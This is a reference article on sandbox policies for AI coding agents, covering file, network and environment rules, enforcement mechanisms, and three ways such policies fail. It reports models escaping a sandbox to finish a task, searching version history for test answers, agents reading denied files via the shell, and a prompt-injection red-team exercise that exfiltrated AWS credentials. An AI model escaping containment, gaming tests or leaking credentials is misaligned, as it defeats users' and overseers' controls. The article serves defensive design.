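# Sandbox policies for AI agents: rules for files, network and environment variables, and how they change after bypasses

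## What a sandbox policy is and how it can fail

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what a process and its child processes can reach. A sandbox policy is the set of written rules that specify which files those processes may read and write, which network destinations they may contact, and which environment variables they inherit. An environment variable is a named text value that a program receives from the program that started it. Web browsers and phones used sandboxes to run unvetted code long before AI agents existed. Sandboxes became relevant to AI when companies began to offer agents that run shell commands on a developer's own computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

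### How a coding agent acts

A language model cannot run anything by itself. It produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as the shell. In OpenAI's hosted agents, the model only proposes a command, and a separate program runs it (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex on a developer's machine. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of rounds.

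Each shell command starts a new process under the user's account. Without a sandbox, that process can open any file the user can open and start further processes with the same rights.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in `~/work/shop`, and the fix needs one package from registry.npmjs.org, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The machine also has `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds the keys to the developer's Amazon cloud account, and the developer's shell has the environment variable `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which gives access to code repositories on GitHub. The task needs neither. The agent proposes `npm install`, the surrounding program runs it, and npm downloads the package. npm may then run a post-install script written by the package's publisher. The script runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the credentials file, and it inherits the token from the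 shell.

### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering account of its own agents, divides risks by their source. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when someone tells the agent to run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic reports that some Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and others searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers work through files, web pages and tools. They may use prompt injection, which is text that carries an attacker's instructions to the agent, or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

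In the shop project, all three can end with a process opening `~/.aws/credentials` and sending the contents somewhere. The developer may have pasted in a prompt without reading it, the model may have gone looking for credentials after an install failed, or the package may have contained a hostile script. The system call that opens the file looks the same each time, so the enforcing mechanism lacks the information to apply a policy aimed only at attackers. A policy that blocks access to the file works in every case.

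The categories can also overlap. During an internal red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that, among routine setup steps, asked it to send the contents of that same file to an outside address. An attacker wrote the instruction, a user delivered it and the model carried it out. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and on egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) would work against such an attack, because the model received the request as the user's own.

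Training and classifiers lower the odds of harm. Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for single attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection. The rate rises to 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which a patient attacker can make. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system must stay secure even when someone has deceived its user. They study open, extensible assistants and leave out coding agents, whose environments they regard as more tightly controlled. Their argument still applies to coding agents because it rests on how easily text can steer a model, whatever the product.

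### Policy, enforcement and permission prompts

A policy is text in a settings file, and it has no effect until it is enforced, meaning that an operating-system or proxy mechanism applies it to a running process. The same policy may need quite different enforcement on different machines. For example, Codex's `workspace-write` mode permits edits inside the project. According to Vaughan's independent notes, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), Codex enforces this mode with a Seatbelt profile on macOS; bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux; and restricted tokens with firewall rules on Windows. A test of the policy on a Mac is therefore weak evidence about the same policy on Linux.

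Permission prompts are a separate control. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code evaluates permission rules against the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system applies the sandbox to the process as it runs. The sandbox therefore holds even if a command does more than its name suggests, as `npm install` does. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person who approves such a command judges the step they can see, whereas the sandbox limits everything that step sets off. People also tire of prompts and stop reading them.

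An agent may also be able to run commands outside its sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, where none of the sandbox's limits apply. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier has to approve the retry. If an existing rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Users who want a firm boundary have to turn off these retries with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting.

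### Permission rather than exclusion

An allowlist specifies the only things a process may reach, while a denylist specifies what it may not reach and permits everything else. A default-deny policy uses the allowlist approach throughout, refusing anything that no rule allows.

The classic argument for default-deny comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. The paper credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, and Saltzer (1974) had already listed it among the lessons of Multics, an early time-sharing system. The argument is that designers' mistakes are easier to notice when access is denied by default. A developer who writes an allowlist for the shop project and forgets npm's cache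 directory will see an error almost at once and add the missing rule. If the developer instead writes a denylist and forgets `~/.aws`, the install will succeed, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years because normal work doesn't use that path.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also sceptical of reusing the results of earlier checks. Default-deny gives little protection without complete mediation, because the default isn't applied to requests that arrive by an unchecked route. Pirch and colleagues likewise say that a sandbox for agents is effective only if it mediates all the relevant effects. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while least privilege,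 the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires, had become a staple of security practice.

A system fails closed if it refuses an action when a check or mechanism cannot run, and fails open if it allows the action anyway. A product can have default-deny rules and still fail open. Claude Code's list of allowed network domains starts empty, but by default it runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit at startup instead.

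Defaults differ between products and between kinds of access. Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default mode and, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, starts with network access off. Claude Code ships with its sandbox off. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only to the working directory and a few other directories, but they can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so turning it on and changing nothing else on the shop machine leaves `~/.aws/credentials` readable and `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the environment.

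### Enforcement mechanisms

A program reaches files, networks and other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandbox enforcement happens when a program makes these calls.

Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS. A program supplies a profile, and the kernel refuses any file access, network connection or process launch that the profile does not permit. Network control is coarse in practice. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a profile that either omits network permissions altogether or opens only the local ports of a proxy, so the profile cannot allow some websites and block others. Seatbelt also does not restrict applications outside the profile. Claude Code therefore blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another, because a command that could send them could launch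 other applications outside the sandbox.

Linux namespaces give a process a private view of the system, with its own directories, process list and network. Bubblewrap is a tool that sets them up without administrator rights. A command cannot see files that bubblewrap leaves out of its view, and it cannot write to directories that bubblewrap mounts read-only. Claude Code also places each command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. Like Seatbelt, a namespace cannot filter by host name. Bubblewrap needs the host system's permission to create namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 denies by default. Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap works only in a weaker mode that exposes information about other processes.

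Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that restricts access to files by path. It blocks a program from opening a file, whereas bubblewrap hides the file. Codex uses Landlock for files but needs a separate mechanism for the network. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) identifies that mechanism as seccomp. By April 2026, *Codex CLI Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed bubblewrap alongside Landlock and seccomp.

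Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can block the calls that open network connections, but it cannot allow one file and refuse another because it cannot read the file name that a call points to. Claude Code on Linux can optionally use seccomp to block Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Some of these sockets lead to powerful services. For example, access to the socket of Docker, a container manager, effectively gives access to the whole host.

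gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host's real kernel, which makes flaws in the real one harder to reach. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers on its own servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Nothing on the user's machine is within reach. For the same reason, an agent in such a container could not fix the test in `~/work/shop` unless someone first copied the project in.

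Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, file system and process table. The virtual machine mounts a settings folder and the folder that the user selects, and the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine cannot protect the selected folder from damage. It also hides activity from a company's security software, a problem that Anthropic's enterprise customers raised.

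A network proxy is a program outside the sandbox through which all permitted connections must pass. It can apply rules by host name, which the kernel mechanisms cannot do. It cannot control traffic that takes another route, so Seatbelt or a network namespace must block the other routes. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections.

Environment variables need separate treatment because a process already has them when it starts and makes no system call to fetch them. The program that launches the command has to remove them first, and Claude Code does this for the variables a user lists.

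File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a compromised agent with open network access could send out the keys it can read, while one with open file system access could alter the machine to regain network access.

### Three ways to fail

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Policies for agents miss threats in different ways. The three names below are working labels for this reference, not established terms.

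A rule gap exists when the policy as written permits the harmful act. For example, Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's service, api.anthropic.com. A planted file got the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there.

An enforcement fault occurs when the policy forbids an act but the software does not apply the rule. For example, if a program checks a file path before it resolves symbolic links (files that point to another location), a link inside a permitted folder can give access to a forbidden folder.

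A sandbox policy has a coverage gap when the agent can act through a process or channel that the policy does not govern. In Claude Code, a sandbox rule against reading `~/.aws/credentials` stops shell commands from reading the file, but not the agent's built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Similarly, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent further abilities.

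The division matters mainly for choosing a repair. A rule gap needs a better rule, an enforcement fault needs corrected code, and a coverage gap needs a wider boundary, such as a container around the whole agent and not just its shell. Some failures are hard to classify. Anthropic describes the Cowork upload as a failure of its custom proxy, but the proxy applied the rule it had, which was too broad. In Claude Code before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had forbidden. This is better described as an enforcement fault, because the software did not honour a prohibition the user had written, though it looks like a rule gap if the order of precedence between settings files counts as part of the policy.

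## Product documentation: rules for files

A file policy is usually a short list of directories. Whether a command may open a particular file also depends on where relative paths start, whether the software follows links before it checks them, and which rule prevails when two overlap. Vendors describe these details in their product documentation. Because documentation describes intended behaviour, it is good evidence of gaps in the rules but weak evidence of faults in how they are enforced.

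### From a path to a decision

A sandbox has to resolve the requested path, find the rules that match it, rank those rules, and then allow or refuse the request.

The first step in resolving a path is to make it absolute. If a command running in `/home/dev/work/shop` asks for `config/db.json`, the kernel resolves this to `/home/dev/work/shop/config/db.json`. Relative paths in the policy need a starting point too. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a rule that begins with `/` is absolute and one that begins with `~/` starts at the home directory. A rule that begins with `./`, or has no prefix, starts at the project root if it is in the project's settings file, and at `~/.claude` if it is in the user's settings file. A policy that blocks the home directory and reopens `.` therefore makes the project readable only if the policy is in the project's settings file. NVIDIA's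 OpenShell, a sandbox runtime for agents, avoids this ambiguity by rejecting policy paths that are relative or contain `..`.

Suppose the shop project contains a link called `notes` that points to `/home/dev/.ssh`, the folder for the developer's login keys. If the software checks only the text of a request for `/home/dev/work/shop/notes/id_ed25519`, it approves the request because the path begins with the project's own path. The kernel then follows the link and opens the private key. If the software resolves the link before checking, it gets `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` and refuses. Anthropic lists checking the unresolved path as a pitfall in the design of Claude Cowork's file controls. A program that resolves links itself can still be bypassed, because the link can change between the check and the opening of the file. Seatbelt and Landlock prevent this because the kernel resolves the path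 and applies the rule in one operation.

The paths in the rules may also pass through symbolic links. Some developers make `~/.claude` a link into a folder of version-controlled settings. On macOS, Claude Code then blocks both the link and the real location.

Small differences in spelling can change which paths a rule matches. Before version 2.1.224, Claude Code passed a trailing slash through to the sandbox, so a rule against reading `~/.aws/` did not protect the files inside, although a rule for `~/.aws` did. Wildcards work in all of Claude Code's path lists on macOS but in fewer of them on Linux. Square brackets can be part of a directory's name or a pattern that matches one character. Anthropic warns in its settings reference that a rule that allows reading `./app/[slug]` also allows reading directories such as `app/s`.

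When read rules overlap, Claude Code's sandbox applies the one with the narrower path, so a block on a single file holds even if a broader rule allows access to the folder containing it. The earlier *Sandboxing* page gave `allowRead` precedence over `denyRead` without that qualification. Permission rules, which govern the agent's built-in tools, work differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code also copies its deny rules for the Read tool into the sandbox's list, so the same deny rule can have exceptions for shell commands but not for the Read tool.

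Landlock, which some sandboxes use to enforce file rules, cannot block a path inside a directory that another rule allows. When a policy contains such a conflict, Assay, a small sandboxing tool that uses Landlock, prints a warning and switches to an audit mode that provides no containment. With the `--fail-closed` option, it exits instead. OpenShell also uses Landlock, but its file policy lists only permitted paths, so this conflict does not arise.

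If no rule matches, the default applies. In Claude Code, the default is to allow a read and refuse a write.

### Read and write defaults

The vendors' documentation gave the following defaults in October 2026.

Claude Code's sandbox allows reading nearly all files. It allows writing to the working directory, a temporary directory belonging to the user, and any directory the user has added for the session, though the *Sandboxing* page listed only the working directory. Claude Code merges path lists from several settings files and restricts which of those files can loosen a rule.

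Codex's `workspace-write` mode lets the agent edit files in the current directory and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`, but edits elsewhere need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends this mode for folders under version control and a `read-only` mode for other folders. This makes sense because Git can restore committed work after a bad edit, whereas other folders may have no earlier copy.

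Docker Sandboxes run the agent in a virtual machine. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the only host directories the agent can reach are those the user mounts and a shared store of skills (reusable instructions for agents), which is read-only by default. No policy setting can give the agent access to the rest of the host. Inside the virtual machine the agent has administrator rights, and within a mounted project it can read, change or delete any file.

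OpenShell policies list read-only paths and writable paths, and processes cannot open any others. The defaults in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* make system directories such as `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` read-only, and `/sandbox` and `/tmp` writable. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* also lists a few device and process paths that ordinary programs need. OpenShell rejects policies that make `/` writable.

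This default-deny policy can still fail open. In OpenShell's default `best_effort` mode, if one listed path does not open, the sandbox skips it and applies the remaining rules. This is safe because a missing allowlist entry only reduces access. If the kernel lacks Landlock, or if none of the listed paths open, the sandbox runs with no Landlock restrictions and logs a high-severity finding. The `hard_requirement` setting stops the sandbox from starting in any of these cases.

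Products also differ in when a file rule can change. OpenShell fixes its file policy when it creates the sandbox, so adding a path requires creating a new one. Claude Code applies an edited list to the next command.

### Six agent programs and 290 reports of misuse

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the file controls of six coding agents. It treats the agents' built-in file tools separately from the shell, because a path rule on a built-in tool does not apply to shell commands.

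| Program | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Optional, bubblewrap |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | On, with fallback, Landlock |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | Optional, Docker |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, with fallback, Landlock |
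| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | Optional, bubblewrap |

"Fallback" means that the program offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. None of the six programs has a sandbox that is on by default and has no fallback. Parts of the comparison are already out of date. For example, it lists Landlock as Codex's mechanism, but OpenAI's current documentation lists bubblewrap with seccomp.

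The same paper analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its output. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The reports can be used to study how harm occurs but not to estimate how often, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

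In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to do what its file tools could not. For example, when a built-in tool denied access to a file, the agent printed the file with `cat`. A rule written only for the file tools doesn't cover shell commands. An operating-system sandbox around the shell closes this gap.

In 42% of the incidents and attacks, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets. A sandbox that confines writes to the project would stop much of the damage to system and personal files. It would not stop an agent from reading and leaking secrets, or from damaging files inside the project, as when one agent discarded uncommitted work.

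### Open or closed reads

These products differ most in which files they let the agent read. Claude Code allows unrestricted reads by default, while OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Claude Cowork make the user's other files inaccessible by default.

The case for open reads is that development tools depend on files across the machine. Programs read settings from the home directory, and people often work in several directories at once. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. The program then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led some users to disable the sandbox entirely. A strict rule that leads users to disable the sandbox protects them less than a looser rule they would have kept.

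*Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a guide from the German software company makandra, gives an idea of the upkeep involved. Its configuration blocks the home directory and then reopens 13 locations, including Git settings, version managers for Ruby and Node, a cache of test browsers and a second project. It also runs all `git` commands outside the sandbox. The list seems to contain a mistake. The guide puts it in the user's settings file, where, according to Anthropic, the entry `.` refers to `~/.claude` and not to the project, so the project would remain unreadable unless another rule opened it.

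The argument for blocking reads by default is that it protects credentials. NVIDIA cites the theft of SSH keys and cloud credentials as a reason to confine agents to declared paths. Leaked secrets account for 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, and backups cannot undo a leak. In the red-team exercise at Anthropic, Claude sent out the AWS credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude Code users can block named credential files, or on Linux mask them with a placeholder, but they have to know where each tool keeps its secrets. A newly installed tool can add a credential file that the list does not cover, which is the weakness of denylists that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

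How much read restrictions interfere with an agent's work depends largely on where its tools are installed. Docker's virtual machine and OpenShell's sandbox have their own system directories and programs, so an agent can work there without access to the developer's home directory. An agent that runs directly on the developer's machine uses the tools installed there, and each one may need an exception. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks reads of home directories and mounted volumes but keeps the working directories readable. When Codex restricts reads on macOS, it can allow a predefined set of system paths so that common tools keep working.

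Zhong and colleagues reject the choice between a fixed permissive policy and a fixed strict one. In 130 reports, they found rigid policies among the causes, because a permissive policy allowed the misuse or a strict one led the user to turn protection off. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It asks the user when a command tries to open a path that no rule covers, and by default it asks before any access to the home directory. The prompt names the file, such as a private key, whereas an ordinary permission prompt shows only the command. YoloFS also holds every change in a staging area until the user accepts it, and it takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier state.

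Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task and stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less user interaction. The first test was small, and YoloFS's developers ran both. Staging can't prevent an unwanted read, so YoloFS has to request permission before the file opens.

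### Protected paths inside a writable directory

Some files in a project control programs that run outside the sandbox, so write access to the project can let a sandboxed command act outside it too. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs at events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command could write one, the script would run with the developer's full rights the next time the developer committed from an ordinary terminal. Commands added to a shell start-up file would run the same way when someone opened a new terminal. Even more directly, a command that could edit the agent's own settings could grant itself permissions for the next session.

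Claude Code therefore refuses writes to certain paths even where the surrounding directory is writable. Anthropic lists four groups:

- the agent's settings, skills, hooks and tool-server configuration, in the working directory and in every directory above it;
- shell start-up files, `.gitconfig`, editor settings, and the `hooks` and `config` entries inside `.git`, in the working directory;
- files that would make the working directory look like a bare Git repository, from which Git would then take its configuration;
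- most of the contents of `~/.claude`, along with the agent's stored login.

An `allowWrite` entry that covers one of these paths does not lift this protection. The only way to remove it is to turn off file isolation completely. If an allow rule could lift it, developers could easily do so by accident. For example, a developer who made the whole home directory writable so that a build tool could store its cache would also make the policy file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, writable.

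The protection interferes with some ordinary work. `git merge` and `git checkout` fail if they need to replace a protected file, and the user then has to run the command outside the sandbox.

Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Git writes to this directory when it records a commit, so commits fail inside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks only the parts of `.git` that can cause programs to run, so commits still work. Docker Sandboxes protect nothing inside a mounted project, so agents can change Git hooks and build scripts. Docker advises users to review these files after a session. The virtual machine contains the agent while it runs, but a changed hook stays on the host and runs there later.

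A rule that covered only existing files would let a command create `.claude/settings.json` in a project that does not have one. Seatbelt can block a path whether or not a file is there. Bubblewrap works by mounting things over existing paths, so on Linux Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder at the protected path, runs the command and then removes the placeholder. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and later attempts to save settings there fail until the user deletes it. For the bare-repository files on Linux, Claude Code instead deletes any that appear while a command is running. OpenAI says Codex's own folders, `.codex` and `.agents`, are protected when they exist as directories. Read literally, this rule would not stop a command from creating them in a project that does not have them yet.

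### Mount modes

A virtual machine can also limit what the agent does with a folder it can see. Claude Cowork mounts a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only suits reference material that the agent should not change. Read-write without deletion suits documents that the agent should add to or revise but that the user may not have backed up. Company administrators can also restrict which folders employees may mount.

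Blocking deletion prevents only some data loss, because an agent that can write to a file can also empty it or replace its contents. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, overwriting and other harmful writes made up 44% of cases and deletion 39%. Some agents cut files to zero bytes or replaced source code with stubs. Protecting files against such damage requires a backup or a staging area.

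### A file policy for the shop project

The failing test in `~/work/shop` needs the project's files and npm's download cache, which is in `~/.npm`. In this example, the project also has a `.env` file with database passwords, which the test does not use. The following policy blocks access to the home directory, then allows access to what the task needs. It belongs in the project's settings file, `~/work/shop/.claude/settings.json`, so that `.` refers to the project.

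```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.npm"],
      "allowWrite": ["~/.npm"]
    }
  }
}
```

Under Claude Code's current rules, six requests come out as follows. The last uses the `notes` link to the developer's SSH folder.

| Request | Rules that match | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `~/work/shop/package.json` | Deny `~/`, allow `.` | Allow `.`, the narrower path | Allow |
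| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Deny `~/` | Deny `~/` | Refuse |
| Read `~/work/shop/.env` | Deny `~/`, allow `.`, deny `./.env` | Deny `./.env`, the narrowest path | Refuse |
| Write to `~/.npm/_cacache` | Allow writing to `~/.npm` | Allow writing to `~/.npm` | Allow |
| Write `~/work/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Default write access to the project, protected path | Protected path | Refuse |
| Read `~/work/shop/notes/id_ed25519` | Deny `~/`, once the link resolves to `~/.ssh` | Deny `~/` | Refuse |

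On Linux, the fourth result requires `~/.npm` to exist before the command starts, because Claude Code ignores a write rule for a missing path.

The first and third results depend on the order of precedence. If allow rules always took precedence, as the earlier *Sandboxing* page stated for reads, both `package.json` and the passwords in `.env` would be readable. If deny rules always took precedence, as they do for Claude Code's permission rules, the block on `~/` would cover both files, and `npm install` would fail because npm could not read `package.json`. The developer would notice the failed install immediately but could easily miss the exposed passwords.

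## Product documentation: rules for network destinations

The file policy for the shop project stops npm's post-install script from reading `~/.aws/credentials`, but the script can still read the project's source code. Network rules determine whether it can send that code anywhere. Most products write these rules as lists of host names and apply them in a proxy. A list's effect depends on how traffic reaches the proxy and on what happens to a host that no rule covers.

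### One connection through Claude Code's proxy

When the agent runs `npm install` inside Claude Code's sandbox, the command can reach the network only through the proxy. Claude Code therefore starts it with environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` set to the proxy's address. npm reads the variable, connects to the proxy and requests a connection to registry.npmjs.org on port 443. A port number identifies a service on a machine, and 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic.

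According to Anthropic, the proxy then handles the request as follows:

1. It compares the host name and port with the denied domains and refuses the connection if one matches.
2. It compares them with the allowed domains. If none matches, the command waits while the user or a classifier decides, or the proxy refuses at once if the user has chosen a strict allowlist.
3. It looks up the IP addresses behind the name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses.
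4. It connects to the server and relays data in both directions.

The third step is necessary because an allowlist contains names, and whoever controls a name can point it at any address. Without this check, an allowed name could lead to a local address, such as 127.0.0.1 (the developer's own machine) or 169.254.169.254 (where cloud providers run a metadata service for their virtual machines). Claude Code gained the check in version 2.1.284.

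The check has exceptions. The proxy allows `localhost` to resolve to the developer's machine, and an allowed company host name to resolve to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8. If a command uses an IP address directly, there is no name to look up, so the allowed domains and the permission mode determine whether it can connect. The proxy also skips the check for connections it forwards to a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy looks up the name.

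### Why some tools cannot connect

The proxy variables direct traffic to the proxy, but a program can ignore them and open its own connection, as most database drivers do. The sandbox enforces the policy by having no direct route out, so a connection that bypasses the proxy cannot reach its destination.

This produces two kinds of failure that need different repairs. If npm requests a forbidden host through the proxy, it gets an HTTP 403 error, and adding the host to the allowlist fixes it. If a database driver opens its own connection on Linux, it reports "Network is unreachable" or fails to resolve the name, and adding the host doesn't help. Plain `ssh` fails in the same way, as does anything that does not use TCP, the protocol for ordinary web traffic, including `ping`, tools that use UDP, and HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. Git over SSH is different because Claude Code tunnels it through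 the proxy. This works on Linux but fails on macOS, where the tunnel cannot authenticate to the proxy.

To get a database client working, Anthropic suggests listing its command under `excludedCommands`, which runs it outside the sandbox. This removes the command's file limits as well as its network limits, and if the command is a script in the project, the agent can edit it before running it. Anthropic therefore pairs the exclusion with a rule that prompts the user before each run.

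Docker Sandboxes need no such exclusion for TCP tools. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, traffic from a program that does not use the proxy variables goes through a transparent proxy that applies the same policy. A database driver can therefore work under a rule that names the database's host and port. OpenShell routes all traffic from the sandbox's network namespace to its proxy, so even a program that does not use the variables can connect only to the proxy.

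Access to servers on the developer's own machine is also a problem. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has a private `localhost`, so a test can reach a server that the same command started but not a database running in a container on the host. On macOS, the `allowLocalBinding` setting makes such servers reachable, but it opens every local port, which may include one used by a debugger that accepts instructions without a password.

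### Building a network block on Windows

The difference between directing traffic and blocking it shaped the Windows version of Codex. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes two designs. OpenAI had first considered the isolation tools included with Windows. AppContainer suits programs whose needs the developer can list in advance, which is not possible for a coding agent. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's files and tools, and Windows Home does not include it.

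The first design did not require administrator rights, so it could not use Windows Firewall. Codex instead set the proxy variables to a local address with no working proxy, made Git's SSH command exit immediately, and put dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs in the search path. Git and package installers failed as intended. Wiesen nevertheless calls the protection "advisory", because it did not affect programs that opened their own connections. Hostile code could bypass it deliberately, as harmless programs with their own networking code would by accident.

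Windows Firewall can block outbound traffic by user, program, address or port, but none of these applied only to the sandboxed commands. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the machine, and a rule for the developer's account would have blocked everything the developer ran. Codex attached an identifier to the sandboxed processes, but firewall rules cannot match that kind of identifier.

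In the second design, Codex creates two Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and runs commands under one or the other so that the firewall can match traffic by account. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account. Setup requires administrator rights. Codex also has to grant the new accounts permission to read the developer's files, because one Windows user normally cannot read another's profile, and it needs a separate helper program to start commands under those accounts.

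The firewall rule covers the whole account, so it cannot allow some websites and block others. OpenAI's configuration examples for Windows still list an `unelevated` mode alongside `elevated`. A user who relies on the network block should check which mode is active.

### How rules match hosts

Similar host patterns can mean different things in different products. The table compares the rules in OpenAI's Codex documentation with those in Docker's *Policy concepts*.

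| Pattern | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only | That host only |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains, but not `example.com` | One level of subdomain, such as `api.example.com` |
| `**.example.com` | `example.com` and its subdomains | Subdomains at any depth |

In Docker's syntax, a rule that denies `*.example.com` does not cover `v2.api.example.com`, so that host stays reachable if the developer otherwise permits all traffic. Claude Code also takes allowed hosts from the permission rules for its WebFetch tool, which downloads web pages. The sandbox supports only a leading `*.` or a bare `*` in those rules, so a rule for `example.*` works for WebFetch but has no effect on shell commands. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell allows wildcards only in the first part of the host name.

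In both Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes, an entry without a port covers every port on the host. The entry `registry.npmjs.org` therefore permits more than npm needs, and `registry.npmjs.org:443` is stricter.

When an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule wins in Claude Code, Codex and Docker Sandboxes. A developer therefore cannot deny `*.example.com` and then make an exception for `api.example.com`. Claude Code's file rules differ, because the narrower path decides. Docker used to permit exceptions for hosts, since the most specific pattern won under the March 2026 version of its *Network policies*. An old Docker policy that depends on an exception would now block the host, and developers are likely to notice the error.

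IPv6 addresses can make an entry ambiguous because they contain colons, which also separate a host from a port. For example, `::1:443` could be a complete address, or it could be port 443 on `::1`, the local machine. In a deny list, Claude Code blocks every reading that makes sense. In an allow list, it uses the reading with a port if that one is clear, and otherwise it may drop the entry. Mistakes therefore tend to produce too little access, except that a deny entry with no valid reading blocks nothing. Since version 2.1.229, users can avoid the problem by writing `[::1]:443`, and the `claude doctor` command lists unreliable entries.

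### Network defaults

The products differ in what they allow before anyone writes a rule.

| Product | Starting point | A host that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Empty allowlist | Ask the user or a classifier |
| Codex on the user's machine | Network off | Ask before running a command that needs the network |
| Docker Sandboxes, local | The user picks a preset | Depends on the preset |
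| OpenShell | Endpoints in its default policy | Block, and show the request to the operator |

Codex has the simplest default, but its network settings are easy to get wrong. Turning on `network_access` gives commands unrestricted direct access to the internet. A separate feature, `network_proxy`, restricts them to listed domains, and it is off by default. A developer who wants to permit one host needs both settings. Turning on only `network_proxy` is a safe mistake because the network stays off. Once both are on, an empty domain list permits no external hosts. Unlike Claude Code's proxy, this one can also carry UDP, and does so by default for programs that support the SOCKS5 proxy protocol.

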